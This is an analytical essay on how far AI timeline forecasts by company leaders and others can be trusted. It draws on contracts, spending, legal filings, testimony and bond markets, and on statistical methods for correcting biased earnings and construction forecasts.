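At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, which moves the start of the final surge to around December 2027. The 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 become 51, which moves the end of the surge to mid-2029. The group also expects computing power to grow more slowly in later years, so its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

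The 65% is an average of very different results. In the story, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score then was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. AI also sped up research less than predicted. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but the group preferred to average by category because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which it thought mattered less. This choice made its own forecast look worse, which is a good reason to trust the grading. The group also said that its timelines had lengthened during 2025.

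AI progress sped up in 2026, but probably not enough to catch up with the scenario in *AI 2027*. At that scenario's pace, by the end of 2026 an AI should complete coding tasks that would take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability. METR's latest figure is 27 hours with 50% reliability.

### The case against deferring to insiders

In December 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to insiders about AI's future. Industry leaders had said for years that making models bigger would keep improving them. Shortly before the three wrote, reports appeared that several leading companies had run into trouble with their next models, and many insiders suddenly began to say that progress would come from other methods, such as letting models reason longer about each problem.

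Insiders see unreleased models, but Narayanan and colleagues thought this put them at most a few months ahead, which matters little in a three-year forecast. They pointed out that universities have just as much technical expertise, and that forecasting AI mostly requires extending trends, along with an understanding of business and society that engineers often lack. They considered insiders' advantages small and their incentive to say certain things a large disadvantage. They noted that Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling while OpenAI was raising money for it, and began to talk about its limits once he ran a start-up with much less to spend.

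Their main example of a poor record was self-driving cars. They correctly predicted that longer reasoning would help most with problems that have clear answers, such as mathematics and coding, and that progress would become less even. Their argument has held up best on deployment, where Amodei's forecast about code and Altman's about agents both came true late, if at all.

Inside information was more useful than they allowed. The same month, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. An insider who had seen o3 in November had good reason to change their forecast of AI progress in mathematics over the next two years. Insiders were only weeks ahead of the public, but in those weeks the old trend had stopped being a good guide.

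They were also too confident that better AI would be slow to affect the economy. They called the link between AI's capabilities and its usefulness "extremely weak" and thought it might take a decade or more to build products that made full use of 2024's AI. Revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year. OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to relying on them daily in under eight months, though these researchers are not typical workers. Adoption may be slower elsewhere, so the estimate of a decade could still prove right.

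The benefit of no longer deferring to insiders depended on which forecasters one followed instead. Someone who switched in 2024 to the tournament's superforecasters would have been badly misled about mathematics, while the AI Digest respondents, many of whom worked in AI, would have provided excellent forecasts of test scores. Sceptics also have financial interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor are known for their book *AI Snake Oil*. They suggested settling the matter by grading every prediction about AI that prominent insiders had made in the past ten years. That would be far better evidence than any list of famous forecasts, including the one above.

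### What the record shows about each kind of claim

Forecasts of test scores have been good for the next year but too low for several years ahead. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and tournaments, because company leaders rarely publish numerical forecasts of test scores. The theory predicts that leaders' forecasts should be less biased when people can check them quickly. OpenAI's intern forecast fits that prediction because it came true on time, but it is only one case. Amodei's forecast about code is a counterexample, since it did not come true within the six months he gave it.

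People with a financial stake in AI have predicted deployment too early, by roughly six months to a year for coding and agents and by more than five years for self-driving cars. The error is larger for cars because a robotaxi has to handle rare dangers in public, while a software company can adopt a coding agent in an afternoon and undo its mistakes. Predictions that AI will soon run laboratories or factories are probably more like the ones about cars. But revenue is also a measure of deployment, and the forecasters who got it wrong were mostly outside the companies and expected it to grow more slowly than it did.

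Almost no AGI forecasts have reached their target dates. Musk's have failed, and Anthropic's and Aschenbrenner's are still open. AI's success in mathematics makes early dates more plausible than they looked in 2024, but it doesn't confirm them, because AI has advanced fastest on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and much of human work is hard to check.

These track records can't show how much of the leaders' error comes from money. The people with the largest stakes also know more about unreleased models than anyone else, and they tend to be the kind of people who start ambitious companies. Musk might have made the same premature predictions about self-driving cars without owning Tesla shares. Taylor's collection contains equally wild forecasts from people with no known stake. One anonymous commentator expected AI to score 75% on a very hard exam by the end of 2025, but the best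 result Taylor found at that point was 37.2%. Another thought an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. They may have wanted attention or just been excitable.

Expertise and temperament can also hide a bias. Suppose leaders would tend to forecast an event two years too late because of their expertise or temperament, but a financial stake moves their forecasts two years earlier. Their average error would be zero, so they would look unbiased even though the stake had influenced their forecasts.

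Very few pairs of forecasters with similar knowledge but different stakes have publicly given probabilities for the same event. Greenblatt and Anthropic come close to being such a pair in their forecasts of powerful AI by early 2027, if Anthropic did mean about 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, Greenblatt's Brier score will be 0.004 and Anthropic's will be 0.25 (lower is better). If it does, his will be 0.88 and Anthropic's will be 0.25. Either result will be evidence of who understood AI's progress better, but it won't show whether Anthropic's stake affected its forecast, because Anthropic also knows more than Greenblatt about its own unreleased models.

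## Contracts, spending and private statements as evidence of what companies believe

AI company leaders' past forecasts have often been too early, but that record doesn't show whether they believed what they said. Their contracts, purchases, testimony and private emails may help show this. A leader risks little by naming an early date in an interview, but her company can lose billions of dollars by acting on that date if it is wrong, and lying about it under oath is a crime.

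A leader who publicly gives an early date for an AI capability but signs contracts that make sense only for a later one is probably distorting her forecast. A similar comparison exposed the affiliated stock analysts who praised a company's stock while forecasting earnings low enough for its managers to beat. If the leader's words and actions match, she probably believes the date, although the belief may still be biased. Many actions make sense under either date, so they don't show whether she is sincere.

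### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose money if OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, but only from before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording of this restriction from 2019 until it ended. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as a court exhibit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

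| Agreement | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What ended once AGI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights, though one source said it kept access until 2030 regardless |
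| October 2025 | Not stated in the announcement | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's access to research methods, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's models to developers through Microsoft's cloud |
| April 2026 | No longer matters | Nobody | Nothing |

The reported $100 billion condition put AGI, as the contract defined it, well into the future. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029. Around the same time, Altman was saying that AGI would probably arrive before January 2029. He and the contract used different definitions of AGI, so the two timelines do not contradict each other. The condition also concerned what the systems were capable of earning, so OpenAI might have argued that it had met the condition long before anyone received the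 money.

An early declaration of AGI would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, or $2 billion for every $10 billion it earned. Ending the payments would have saved OpenAI that $2 billion. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered roughly $0.5 billion of the saving and been about $1.5 billion worse off. Some OpenAI executives reportedly saw the clause as a way to get a better contract.

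The terms OpenAI (2025) announced that October reduced Microsoft's risk. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI could no longer end the payments without the panel's agreement. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions.

Microsoft's wish for this protection suggests that its executives sincerely believed AGI might arrive before 2032, but they needn't have thought it likely. If access to the models was worth $100 billion to Microsoft, a 5% chance of losing it would have justified giving up as much as $5 billion for protection. Microsoft's wish for protection therefore does little to support any particular date for AGI.

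In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their payment terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through other cloud companies. Five months later, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

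If OpenAI's leaders had expected to convince the panel by the end of 2026, keeping the clause could have saved the company four years of payments. Giving it up might therefore suggest that they privately expected AGI later than they said. But they got a cap and more customers in return, and they may have doubted that the panel would agree. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out in 2025 that the companies had not said who would choose the experts. We don't know the size of the cap or what it was worth, so we can't treat the trade as evidence of either strategic distortion or sincere belief.

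The timing of Brockman's claim is slightly more informative. Before April, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, but experts would have checked the declaration. By September, declaring AGI no longer affected the payments, and nobody had to verify the claim. The theory predicts that people will make bolder claims when nobody checks them, so the timing is weak evidence of strategic distortion. An innocent explanation is that GPT-6 Astra was much more capable than the models OpenAI had in April.

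### Buying less computing power than the forecast implies

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if it really expected a datacenter full of geniuses within a few years. Amodei had just put the probability of reaching that point at about 50% within one to two years, or perhaps one to three, and at least 95% within ten.

Amodei answered that a company has to reserve datacenters a year or two before it knows how much revenue they will bring in. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could have reserved $1 trillion a year of computing power to match, but small errors in the forecast would have ruined the company.

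| What happens to revenue | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | None |
| Grows fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Grows tenfold each year, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would leave Anthropic bankrupt. He was less sure about revenue than about the technology. He thought trillions in revenue might follow a year or two after the AI geniuses arrived. He could stretch that estimate to five years, though he was sceptical that it would take so long.

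This reasoning is sound, and it explains why spending usually understates a company's forecast. Suppose a company loses three times as much on a unit of computing power it doesn't need as it gains on a unit it does need. Buying another unit then pays only if the chance of needing it is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3). The company should therefore plan its purchases around the date by which it is 75% sure the demand will exist, which is later than its median date.

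Amodei's own probabilities show how far apart those dates can be. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year until it arrives, a 50% chance within two to two and a half years implies a 75% chance within four to five, and a 94% to 97% chance within ten, which is close to the figure he gave. A cautious buyer with these beliefs would plan for 2030 or early 2031, but could honestly say that AGI was more likely than not by the middle of 2028. Any delay before revenue arrives would push the purchases back further.

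Patel disagreed. He said that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses, because the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research if existing companies didn't want them. Amodei replied that each extra dollar of research spending brings a smaller improvement, and that the world couldn't produce that much computing power. Patel answered that a company would gain from spending more if its competitors did.

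Patel's objection has some force because Amodei also said he was fairly confident that the technical date wouldn't be off by much. If he is that confident, most of Anthropic's caution has to come from doubts about how quickly customers will pay. But a system that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can ought to make money sooner than most new products. Patel concluded that Amodei's spending would also make sense for someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected this and said he found it hard to see how AI revenue would fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

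Amodei also argued that the whole industry was spending in line with his forecast. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, and that the amount added would triple every year to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. But he was extending a trend, and companies had not yet committed to spending that much.

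Anthropic's later commitments are firmer evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Spread over five years, that would be $160 billion a year, or sixteen times Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the start of 2026. The total is less than a sixth of the $5 trillion that Amodei said tenfold growth would have justified over five years.

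Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic would plan for hundreds of billions of dollars, so its purchases match what he said. Committing to this much would have been reckless if the company's leaders privately expected AI progress to stall. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that Anthropic's actions don't fully reflect its optimism, but that overextending would kill the company. The spending is decent evidence that Amodei sincerely expects very fast growth, but it doesn't show whether his median date for AGI is 2028 or a few years later.

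A company's spending would be stronger evidence of what its leaders believe if they were spending only their own money. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and commits it to buying $100 billion of computing power. If the bet fails, other shareholders and lenders bear most of the loss, while success could make her one of the richest people in the world. She might take the bet even if she thought it would probably fail. Large commitments also impress investors, so a company could make them partly for publicity.

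Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as informed bets by people with money at risk, but those bets may not be about AGI. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and they show why Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, and told her it explained why he wanted the deal.

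The next month, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from selling it cloud computing. When the companies announced the deal that July, Altman said AGI would be the most important technological development in human history. Microsoft's executives could have doubted that AGI was near and still found the investment worthwhile. The emails show that a billion-dollar investment in an AGI company can be weak evidence of when the investor expects AGI, though they don't suggest that Altman was insincere.

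### What companies tell investors when they can be sued

Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so a prospectus or annual report should be more reliable than a speech. But under America's Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company can usually defeat an investor's lawsuit over a failed forecast if it labelled the forecast as one and added meaningful warnings. Without such warnings, the investor has to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

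The protection doesn't cover false statements about the present, lawsuits by the SEC or a company's first sale of shares to the public. Judges may still excuse a failed forecast in that first sale if it came with specific warnings. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company can be liable for an opinion in the prospectus for such a sale if it didn't hold that opinion, or if leaving out certain facts made the opinion misleading. "We believe AGI will arrive by 2028" could therefore create legal risk in a prospectus, but an investor would struggle to prove that the company's leaders believed something else.

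These rules give companies a reason to include every warning they can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in that section of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

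Some critics think AI leaders talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle this, because the company had a legal reason to include it whether or not its leaders believed it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic emphasised different things to investors than it does in essays about policy. Under the theory, a sincere speaker could do the same, so this difference is at most weak evidence of strategic distortion.

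A company's promises are more informative than its warnings about what might go wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei says much the same in public. This supports the view that Anthropic sincerely expects rapid progress, but the company's prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and a plan to automate AI research doesn't commit anyone to a date.

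The contrast is sharper at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) compares a filing ahead of the company's stock market listing with Musk's recent public statements. Musk was promoting AI datacenters in orbit and settlements on the moon and Mars, while the company told investors that these plans relied on unproven technologies and might never make money. Reuters called the filing far more cautious than Musk's public vision, but noted that securities law requires companies to list such risks.

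Despite the warnings in its filing, SpaceX told investors that its potential market was worth $28.5 trillion, 93% of it from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). An estimate of how much customers might spend has no deadline, so it is as hard to disprove as a vague AGI forecast. The contrast between the warnings and Musk's speeches is what we would expect from strategic distortion, but lawyers would have insisted on the warnings even if he believed everything he said in public.

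Public remarks carry some legal risk too. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports that a shareholder sued Microsoft's leaders in 2026, alleging that they had touted the success of the company's AI products while it was falling behind other developers. The complaint concerns products and competition, and a court can check claims about those more easily than a predicted date for AGI.

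### What Musk said under oath

Musk's forecast under oath was close to his public one. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that AI could be smarter than any human by the end of the year (Air Mail, *The View from Here*). Testifying in April in his case against OpenAI, he said he expected this as soon as 2027 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both statements are hedged, and the small delay fits his habit of moving dates later. If he had been giving the public a date he didn't believe, the threat of perjury should have made him change it more. This suggests that he believed his forecast, or at least that it was too vague to count as a lie.

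His statements about his own company, Tesla, were less consistent. In March he had posted that Tesla would be among the companies that build AGI, and that it would probably be the first to build a humanoid version. Eight weeks later, when a lawyer asked whether Tesla had any concrete plans to pursue AGI, he answered "No" under oath, according to Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* (2026). AIChief's *On the stand, Elon Musk can't escape his own tweets* also quotes him telling the court, "We are not pursuing AGI right now."

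Electrek, which is very hostile to Musk, presents this as proof that he misled Tesla's shareholders. The Verge's *Is Tesla really not working on AGI?* adds that he also told the court Tesla would probably achieve AGI in the long term. His March post gave no date, so the post and his testimony can both be true. But a shareholder who read the post would be unlikely to guess that Tesla had no concrete plans for AGI.

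Musk also had a reason to play down Tesla's ambitions in court, because OpenAI's lawyer was trying to show that Musk's companies competed with OpenAI. He may have exaggerated those ambitions to shareholders, understated them to the jury, or both. This is the clearest sign of strategic distortion in the trial, although it concerns who will build AGI rather than when.

The trial produced little other evidence about timelines. The judge told jurors that the case wasn't technical and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks, according to The Information. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict didn't depend on anyone's forecast.

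The private emails have their own bias. GeekWire notes that Musk's side selected the documents to support his claims. People also exaggerate in private when they want something. In 2017 Altman told Nadella that an OpenAI project to play a video game would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI" while asking Microsoft for a huge amount of computing power. The most useful private evidence would be forecasts that lab staff wrote for internal planning, but the trial made few if any of these public.

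### People who left

If a financial stake biases people towards early forecasts, their forecasts should shift to later dates soon after they give up the stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, is one of the best-known cases. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he believed this would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Soon afterwards he told the *New York Times* that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027.

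He had therefore accepted the loss of his stake and still gave a date as early as those of the company's leaders, which is good evidence that he believed it. It also fits the idea that AI companies attract people who already expect rapid progress, because he had published a scenario of such progress in 2021, before he joined. He later led the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts moved later during 2025, but he had left OpenAI some time before then and the group gave slower progress as a reason. The evidence is imperfect, since OpenAI backed down over the shares and his new organisation attracts more attention when AGI looks close.

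Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left the company for the second time in 2024. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, much later than OpenAI's leaders were saying. People may speak more freely once they leave a company, but we would need a comparable forecast from his time at OpenAI to show that leaving changed his view, because he may always have expected slower progress than his colleagues did.

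Yann LeCun left Meta and founded a company based on an alternative to language models, which gave him a financial reason to doubt them. But he had already voiced the same doubts at Meta, so his stake in the new company can't have caused them.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI and left the industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. His decision suggests that at least some people in the labs sincerely fear AI, but it isn't evidence about when he expects AGI.

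People who leave also aren't a random sample of staff. Some may leave because they no longer expect AGI soon, in which case their forecasts changed before their financial stake did. Others leave because they think AGI is so close that they must warn the public. A few famous departures can't show how losing a stake affects forecasts on average, but these cases give little support to the idea that insiders generally abandon early dates for AGI once they stop being paid.

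### Interest rates and AGI

Bond investors also lose money if they misjudge the future. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates indicate whether these investors expect transformative AI, which they defined as AI that causes either explosive economic growth or human extinction. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save. If many people expected either outcome, borrowers would compete for a smaller amount of savings, and interest rates would rise.

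A standard economic model puts the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, at roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would add two percentage points.

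Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next thirty years. They recognised that the markets might be wrong, in which case anyone who expected transformative AI could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise.

One reply is that AGI might not make people save less. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, and so may anyone who thinks owning capital will matter enormously once machines can do most work. The extra saving would push interest rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have become less worried about extreme outcomes or expected slower growth in consumption, so we can't infer from the fall in yields whether they came to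 expect AGI earlier or later.

Others doubt that investors would notice in time. A trader who bets on rising rates profits only once other investors agree, and she may run out of money before then. If AGI led to extinction, she could not spend her winnings.

The test also depends on growth rather than on AGI itself. The experts Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of only about 4% a year even if AI progress were rapid. In the example above, that would raise the real rate from 3% to 5%. Many other things can move rates by two points, including AI companies' own borrowing. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss whether more than $10 trillion of spending on AI by 2030 will push up interest rates around the world. Rates could then rise because companies are building datacenters, even if few bond investors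 expect AGI.

Low rates in 2023 are therefore modest evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, and weaker evidence that they did not expect AGI as most company leaders define it. Because rates reflect the beliefs of investors, not AI companies, they can't be used to tell whether company leaders sincerely believed their forecasts or distorted them strategically.

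## Statistical methods for correcting biased forecasts, and how well they work

A company's contracts and spending may show that its leaders believe their own forecast, but a sincere forecast can still be years too early. Anyone who plans around it needs an estimate of its error. Researchers have tested several ways to correct biased forecasts, using forecasts of company earnings and construction projects, where the outcome eventually becomes known.

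### Subtracting the average error

The simplest method is to collect past forecasts by people with a stake, find their average error and subtract it from their next forecast. If F is a forecast and A is what actually happened, then

B = average of (F − A) over past forecasts

corrected forecast = new forecast − B

*A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors* (Eric So, 2012) compared stock analysts' forecasts of annual earnings with actual earnings in 51,591 cases from 1980 to 2009. The analysts' consensus was about 22 cents a share too high on average. Subtracting that average error from a new forecast of $2.00 lowers it to $1.78.

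Subtracting a group's average error from its forecasts removes the bias but leaves the scatter. Suppose the group's forecasts of an event are five years too early on average, with a standard deviation of six years. The typical error (root mean square) is √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8 years. A perfect correction for bias would reduce it only to six years.

A consistent error does less harm than an erratic one because people can correct for it. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always 10 cents too high, while another's are off by 5 cents in an unpredictable direction. The first analyst is less accurate, but investors can get the exact figure by subtracting 10 cents from each forecast. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that analysts with more consistent errors had more influence on stock prices, and that consistency mattered more than stated accuracy. Investors therefore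 seem to make at least some of this correction.

A regression can estimate how the error varies from case to case:

error = a + b × stake + c × characteristic + noise

Here "stake" is 1 for a forecaster who has a stake and 0 for one who doesn't, and "characteristic" is a measurable feature of the company, such as its growth. All forecasters share the error a, and b is the extra error associated with a stake. If a is 10 cents and b is 5 cents, an investor should subtract 15 cents from an affiliated analyst's forecast, before any adjustment for the characteristic. The method requires actual outcomes because comparing affiliated analysts with unaffiliated ones would reveal only the 5 cents.

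### Why correcting past errors can mislead

An analyst's forecast also depends on things that researchers can't see, such as pressure from her employer or what a company's managers have told her. These hidden influences are often correlated with characteristics that researchers can see. A regression on past errors then attributes the effects of the hidden influences to the visible characteristics, and work by So shows that this can make the regression's corrections wrong.

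For example, suppose analysts add 20 cents to their forecasts for fast-growing companies that are their banks' clients, but not for other fast-growing ones. Half of the fast-growing companies are clients, but the researcher doesn't know which. She finds that forecasts for fast-growing companies are 10 cents too high on average. If she subtracts 10 cents from all of them, the forecasts for clients are still 10 cents too high and the others are now 10 cents too low. If regulators later stop the analysts from favouring clients, her correction will make all of these forecasts too low.

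Adding data on analysts' affiliations doesn't fully correct the bias, because researchers can't identify every hidden influence and can measure the known ones only roughly. They also can't be sure whether the correction will be too large or too small, because some analysts forecast high to please a company's managers, while others forecast low to give the managers an easy target.

As an alternative, So proposes predicting earnings directly. He used past data to estimate how a company's earnings depended on its figures from the year before, including earnings, dividends, asset growth and share price. He then applied this relationship to each company's latest figures. The calculation doesn't use the analysts' forecasts, so the analysts' incentives can't distort it. The difference between the statistical forecast and the analysts' forecast is the error he expects the analysts to make.

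These statistical forecasts were 11 cents too low on average, which could be due to chance. They predicted analysts' errors better than a regression on past errors that used the same company data. But the analysts' forecasts tracked actual earnings more closely, with a correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for the statistical forecasts. The best forecast combined the two and gave the analysts more weight, despite their bias.

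### Machine-learning benchmarks

van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, built a more elaborate model that includes the analysts' forecasts among its inputs. It can therefore use what analysts know while correcting for their bias. The other inputs are past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios and four measures of the wider economy, such as unemployment.

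The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 2,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. A decision tree repeatedly splits companies into groups and predicts that each company will earn its group's past average. In one example, the tree first separates companies by whether their past earnings were above or below about 5 cents a share. If it stopped there, it would predict 73 cents for every company in the higher group and 6 cents for every company in the lower one. Further splits make the groups smaller and the companies within each group more alike.

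The researchers had at least a million observations for each forecasting horizon, from 1986 to 2019. The percentages below come from their published averages.

| How far ahead | Analysts' average error | As a share of actual earnings | Model's average error | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.8 cents too high | 10% | Under 0.1 cents | 6% |
| Two quarters | 5.3 cents too high | 16% | 0.1 cents too low | 8% |
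| Three quarters | 7.2 cents too high | 21% | 0.2 cents too high | 8% |
| One year | 15.4 cents too high | 13% | 2.7 cents too high | 2% |
| Two years | 38.4 cents too high | 28% | 0.4 cents too low | 6% |

The first three rows cover quarterly earnings and the last two cover annual earnings, so rows are comparable only within each group. In both groups, analysts' bias grows the further ahead they forecast, as the theory of financial stakes predicts. However, van Binsbergen and colleagues take no position on whether incentives or honest mistakes cause the bias.

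The model removed nearly all of the bias but only a small part of the total error. At two years, the typical error fell only from $1.42 to $1.38 a share, because most of it was scatter. Subtracting the average bias of 38.4 cents from every two-year forecast would have worked slightly better, reducing the squared error by 7%, but nobody could have known that average in advance.

Later research casts doubt on how much the machine learning added. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) attributes the apparent large profits from trading against the analysts' predicted errors to look-ahead bias, meaning that the model used information from after the forecast date. Removing the bias eliminated the profits, and simpler linear models forecast earnings just as accurately. *Expectations Matter* compared many machine-learning models and found that 80% of them failed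 to beat the analysts. The best model consistently beat them by correcting predictable biases, though its lead has narrowed in recent years.

The benchmark may also have errors. A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't predict her later errors, because if she regularly revised too far she could learn to revise less. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) found that machine-learning forecasts of earnings also fail this test, often in ways similar to human analysts' forecasts. It attributes this to designers making the models respond cautiously to noisy data. Some of the gap between an analyst's forecast and a model's may therefore be the model's error.

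### Adjusting a project by the record of similar projects

Reference-class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from what happened to similar projects. Planners usually add up the time and cost of each step, and tend to leave out problems they haven't foreseen. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this approach the inside view. The outside view starts from how far similar past projects overran their estimates, whatever the reason.

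Bent Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* introduced the method to British transport projects in 2004. The Treasury had already begun to publish standard percentages, called uplifts, for officials to add to their estimates when they lack better data of their own. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* takes these from a study of large public projects by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald.

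| Type of project | Uplift to duration | Uplift to construction or development cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 39% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 20% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment, software and leading-edge development | 54% | 200% |

These figures are the average past overruns at an early stage of planning, so a project can easily exceed them, although the Treasury calls them upper bounds. In the Treasury's worked example, planners expect a specialist hospital to take 28 months to build. Adding the 39% uplift, about 11 months, gives a corrected estimate of 38.9 months.

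Planners can reduce the uplift by dealing with known causes of delay. In the same example, they hire contractors who have built such hospitals before, reuse a proven design and improve the business case. HM Treasury estimates that these and similar steps address about 24% of the usual overrun, which lowers the uplift from 39% to about 30% and the estimate to 36.3 months. The Treasury wants clear evidence and an independent check before planners reduce the uplift, because optimistic planners could otherwise claim that their project had none of the usual problems.

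Overruns vary, and a single average doesn't show by how much. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) gives the whole distribution, so planners can choose how certain they want to be of finishing on time. Half of the 133 rail projects it examined ran over schedule by 20% or less, and 80% of them by 61% or less. A rail project planned to take five years therefore needs a schedule of six years for a 50% chance of finishing on time, and about eight years for an 80% chance.

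The result depends heavily on which past projects count as similar. Consider a British IT project with a planned duration of three years.

| Past projects used | Number | Time needed for a 50% chance | Time needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects worldwide | 1,318 | 3.0 years | 4.7 years |
| British IT projects | 36 | 4.5 years | 7.2 years |

The British projects are more similar, but there are far fewer of them, so luck affects the result more. According to Oxford Global Projects, the method needs at least 20 projects.

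There is reasonable evidence that reference-class forecasting works in construction. Oxford Global Projects cites a comparison by Batselier and Vanhoucke in which reference-class forecasting was more accurate than two standard methods across 56 projects. Oxford Global Projects maintains the database behind many of these forecasts, so it has some interest in the method's reputation. The British government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail estimates that included uplifts and contingencies were reasonably accurate, with costs rising only 7% on average.

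But an uplift can be badly wrong in a new setting. Chapman found that Swedish road projects typically exceeded their budgets by only 2.7%. Adding the 22% average overrun for roads in the Oxford data would have made a typical Swedish road budget much too large.

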